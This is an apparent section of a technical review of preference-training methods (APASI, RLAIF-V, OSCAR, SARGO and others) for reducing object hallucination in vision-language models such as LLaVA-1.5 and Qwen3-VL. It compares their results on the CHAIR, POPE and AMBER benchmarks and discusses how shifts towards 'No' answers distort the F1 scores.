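Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, p₀ is the probability before training, β sets the strength of the comparison, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

In APASI, Lu and colleagues used a model's own descriptions as the preferred responses and made the rejected versions by replacing about a fifth of the sentences with false ones. Each false sentence named an object that often appears with those already mentioned, and the model completed the sentence without seeing the image. This trains the model to avoid the kind of text that its language prior produces. When the researchers inserted random absent objects instead of likely ones, captions improved only about half as much.

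The table compares APASI with RLAIF-V, which uses a larger model to check the captions. The last column gives F1 on POPE when the prompt was "Describe the image and answer the question."

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR_S | AMBER yes/no F1 | POPE F1 | POPE F1, describing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 51.0 | 74.7 | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| APASI, 23,000 pairs | 38.1 | 86.1 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| APASI, 130,000 pairs | 23.2 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 87.4 |
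| RLAIF-V | 20.8 | 84.5 | 78.9 | – |

Captions improved greatly while POPE scores fell, which looks like another dissociation. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to their training not directly optimising yes/no answers, but that doesn't explain why F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions rose by about 12 points.

AMBER and POPE reward opposite biases. AMBER computes F1 for "No", the right answer to about two thirds of its questions, so a model that always answered "No" would get an F1 of about 80, higher than the unmodified LLaVA-1.5. A shift towards "No" would therefore raise the AMBER score and could lower the POPE score.

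RLAIF-V shows signs of such a shift. In AMBER results listed by Han and colleagues, it raised the share of absent objects that LLaVA-1.5 denied from 71.5% to 90.4%. The precision and recall on attribute questions imply that the model also rejected 28% of true attributes, up from 7%. If APASI had a similar but weaker effect, it also reduced discriminative hallucination, and its lower POPE score reflects more denials of objects that were present. But two other preference-training methods in the same comparison, POVID and CSR, improved all three scores, so a lower POPE score isn't inevitable.

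Describing the image before answering raised F1 on POPE by 1.0 points for the unmodified model and by 2.4 for the model trained on 130,000 pairs. Lu and colleagues conclude that better descriptions help more. The trained model's final F1 is only slightly higher (87.4 against 86.9), but the result is plausible because models tend to take an answer from earlier text when it contains one. Better captions then improve the answer even if the model is no better at checking the image directly.

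Lu and colleagues don't report how many of an image's objects the captions mention, so part of APASI's caption gains could come from leaving objects out. In their tests, deleting only the fifth sentence of each caption cut CHAIR_S from 51.0 to 37.0, slightly more than training on 23,000 pairs did. But each rejected response had as many sentences as the preferred one, so the training didn't directly reward brevity.

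### Listing objects before describing them

Kaul and colleagues trained LLaVA to list objects before each reply, giving each one's place on a three-by-three grid, such as "bottom left", or marking it "absent". The absent objects were often ones that commonly appear with those in the image. At test time, the model made such a list before writing its caption or answering the question.

With labels from COCO alone, LLaVA-1.5's caption precision rose from 69.9% to 87.2%, and the share of objects in the image that it mentioned rose from 56.4% to 76.6%. Shorter or more cautious captions can't explain the higher precision, because they would have mentioned fewer of the objects present. The list before the description works somewhat like a yes/no question, since it names an object in the text and makes the model classify it as present or absent before the description begins.

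On POPE, the remedy halved discriminative hallucination, mostly by making the model less likely to answer "Yes". With additional labels from Visual Genome, another collection of photographs, the share of absent objects affirmed fell from 20% to about 10%. Recall also fell, from 90.8% to 83.7%, so F1 rose only from 86.1 to 86.7. On POPE-C, which asks about all 80 categories, false "Yes" answers fell from about 1.8 to 1.4 per photograph with no loss of recall.

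The improvement may be smaller for other images, because the training used COCO's own categories and labels, and LLaVA-1.5's captions had scored unusually badly on COCO before. The older LLaVA-1.3's recall on POPE-C also fell from 99.2% to 50.4%.

### Using yes/no answers to correct captions

Han and colleagues used the disagreement between a model's captions and its yes/no answers to build training data without human labels. They had the model write three captions for each image, then asked it a yes/no question about every object mentioned. They paired the captions, marked the one with fewer "No" answers as preferred, and discarded ties. They built further pairs from longer answers to questions about images, checking attributes and relations in the same way.

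After DPO training, the share of LLaVA-1.5's AMBER captions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 10.3%, and yes/no F1 rose from 74.7 to 85.2. The captions contained about three quarters fewer false objects (CHAIR fell from 7.8 to 2.0) and still covered 50.2% of the labelled objects, compared with 51.4% before.

The improvement in the answers is less clear. The table gives the share of "No" answers for different kinds of questions, partly calculated from the published precision and recall.

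| AMBER questions | "No" before | "No" after |
|---|---|---|
| Absent objects | 72% | 92% |
| False attributes | 51% | 77% |
| True attributes | 7% | 24% |
| False claims that two objects touch | 60% | 87% |
| True claims that two objects touch | 16% | 50% |

The model answered "No" more often whether or not that was correct. Its sensitivity stayed at about 1.5 for attributes and fell slightly, from 1.2 to 1.1, for contact. So F1 rose mainly because the model's threshold shifted in a direction that raises scores on AMBER. Accuracy on the contact questions fell from 73.9% to 64.5%.

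Training on each kind of data separately shows how far the effects spread. When Han and colleagues ran the unmodified model themselves, they got somewhat better scores than those above.

| Training pairs | Yes/no F1 | Captions with a hallucination | CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 29.4% | 6.5 |
| Captions | 83.3 | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| Answers to questions | 79.9 | 33.6% | 7.3 |
| Both | 85.2 | 10.3% | 2.0 |

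Training on question data alone improved the yes/no answers a little and made the captions slightly worse, while training on captions alone improved both. Even if caption training improved the yes/no answers only by shifting them towards "No", this is evidence that the model does not handle the two formats completely separately, because the captions contained no yes/no answers to learn the shift from.

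The effect on captions was much weaker in a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The share of captions with a hallucination fell only from 26.6% to 25.2%, though yes/no F1 rose from 86.5 to 89.2. One possible reason is that this model's "No" answers identify hallucinated objects in captions less reliably.

### When the model confirms its own errors

Han and colleagues' rule doesn't penalise a caption for mentioning an absent object if the model also says the object is there when asked. Suppose one caption mentions an absent clock and the model answers "Yes" to the clock question, while another mentions a real book and the model answers "No" to the book question. The rule prefers the caption with the clock, so training makes the error more likely.

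The rates that Long and colleagues measured for LLaVA-1.5 show how often this might happen. The model denied 37% of the false objects in its captions and 3.7% of the real ones. Suppose two captions each mention six real objects, and one caption also mentions a false object. If the answers are independent, the rule prefers the correct caption in 41% of cases, prefers the one with the error in 11%, and discards the pair as a tie in 48%. About one in five of the pairs it keeps would train the model to prefer the caption with the error.

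Training did better than this suggests, removing about three quarters of the false objects, more than the 58% that Wang and Lai found LLaVA-1.5 would deny when asked on AMBER. The model may have learned to leave out doubtful objects, including some that it would have affirmed. The remaining hallucinations could be mostly ones that it affirms. The number of contradictions would then fall faster than the number of errors, making the model seem more reliable than it is.

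Chen and colleagues limit this risk by adding labels. Their method, OSCAR, builds captions one sentence at a time. It tries several candidates for the next sentence, completes the caption from each, and uses the results to revise the scores of earlier sentences. It can therefore avoid a sentence that is harmless in itself but tends to lead to a hallucination. Each candidate's value has two parts:

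value = p(the sentence mentions no absent object) + outcome

The first part is the model's own estimate of the sentence's probability. The second, the outcome, is zero if the completed caption mentions a COCO object missing from the image's labels. Otherwise, it is the model's rating of the caption's consistency and fluency, from 0 to 1. The two are added, so a sentence with a self-assessed probability of 0.9 gets a value of 0.9 if the completed caption mentions a clock missing from the labels. A sentence with a probability of 0.7 gets 1.5 if its caption passes the label check and is rated 0.8. The highest- and lowest-valued captions become pairs for DPO, as do competing sentences.

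After three rounds, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S fell from 49.0 to 27.6, but its F1 on POPE rose only from 85.9 to 86.2. Its yes/no F1 on AMBER rose from 75.5 to 80.2, although a model can also raise that score by answering "No" more often. Its captions covered 45.7% of AMBER's objects, down from 49.6%, so some of the improvement in captions came from mentioning fewer objects. The 13-billion-parameter version's CHAIR_S fell further, from 44.8 to 5.4, while its coverage fell from 50.9% to 47.6%.

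Self-verification contributed little by itself. After one round, CHAIR_S was 45.6 with self-verification alone, 44.0 with the outcome score alone and 32.0 with both. OSCAR is therefore only weak evidence that a model can correct itself using only what it already perceives. The label check covers only COCO's 80 categories, and it penalises captions that correctly name objects the annotators missed.

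### Captions from a stronger model

In a pilot experiment by Chen and colleagues, training LLaVA-1.5 on Qwen3-VL's captions made both behaviours worse. The table shows how 10,000 training captions from different sources affected captions on AMBER.

| Source of captions | CHAIR | Captions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.6 | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.2 | 62.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 itself | 7.5 | 30.6% |
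| LLaVA-1.5, selected by OSCAR | 4.5 | 15.4% |

Training LLaVA-1.5 on its own unselected captions changed little, so further training alone wasn't the problem. If the stronger model's captions trained it to guess, as Chen and colleagues believe, that would explain why its yes/no answers also got worse. But much of the rise in faulty captions probably came from length. The share of captions with an error doubled, while the share of mentioned objects that were false rose by only about a fifth, as one would expect if LLaVA-1.5 had learned to write longer descriptions like the stronger model's.

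### Rewarding coverage as well as accuracy

More recent work tries to prevent models from reducing hallucination by leaving objects out of their captions. *SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 with a reward that compares each caption's coverage with that of the original model. If the original caption mentioned four of five labelled objects and the new one mentions three, coverage has fallen by a quarter, so the new caption keeps only three quarters of its credit for avoiding hallucinations. Mentioning additional real objects raises the reward.

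The method also assigns credit to individual tokens. The model scores its caption twice, once normally and once with the image's labels and human captions in the prompt. When a caption is worse than the model's other attempts both overall and on hallucination, training reduces the probability of all its tokens, but less so for those that the labels and human captions support. If a caption correctly names a sink but invents a clock, the tokens for the sink are therefore penalised less.

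The table shows results on AMBER for Qwen3-VL-4B, including two earlier preference-training methods, OPA-DPO and SymMPO.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | CHAIR | Captions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 8.0 | 60.8% | 74.2% |
| OPA-DPO | 5.9 | 38.5% | 66.6% |
| SymMPO | 6.0 | 36.5% | 66.9% |
| SARGO | 3.9 | 36.7% | 76.2% |

SymMPO and SARGO left almost the same share of captions with an error, but SymMPO's captions lost about a tenth of the real objects, while SARGO's gained a few. It seems that caption hallucination in a recent model can fall a lot without a loss of detail, at least when training uses labels. The hallucination tests cover only captions, so we don't know whether Qwen3-VL's yes/no answers changed too. A test of the answers would have to report present and absent objects separately, because a shift towards "No" might not show up in a single F1 score.
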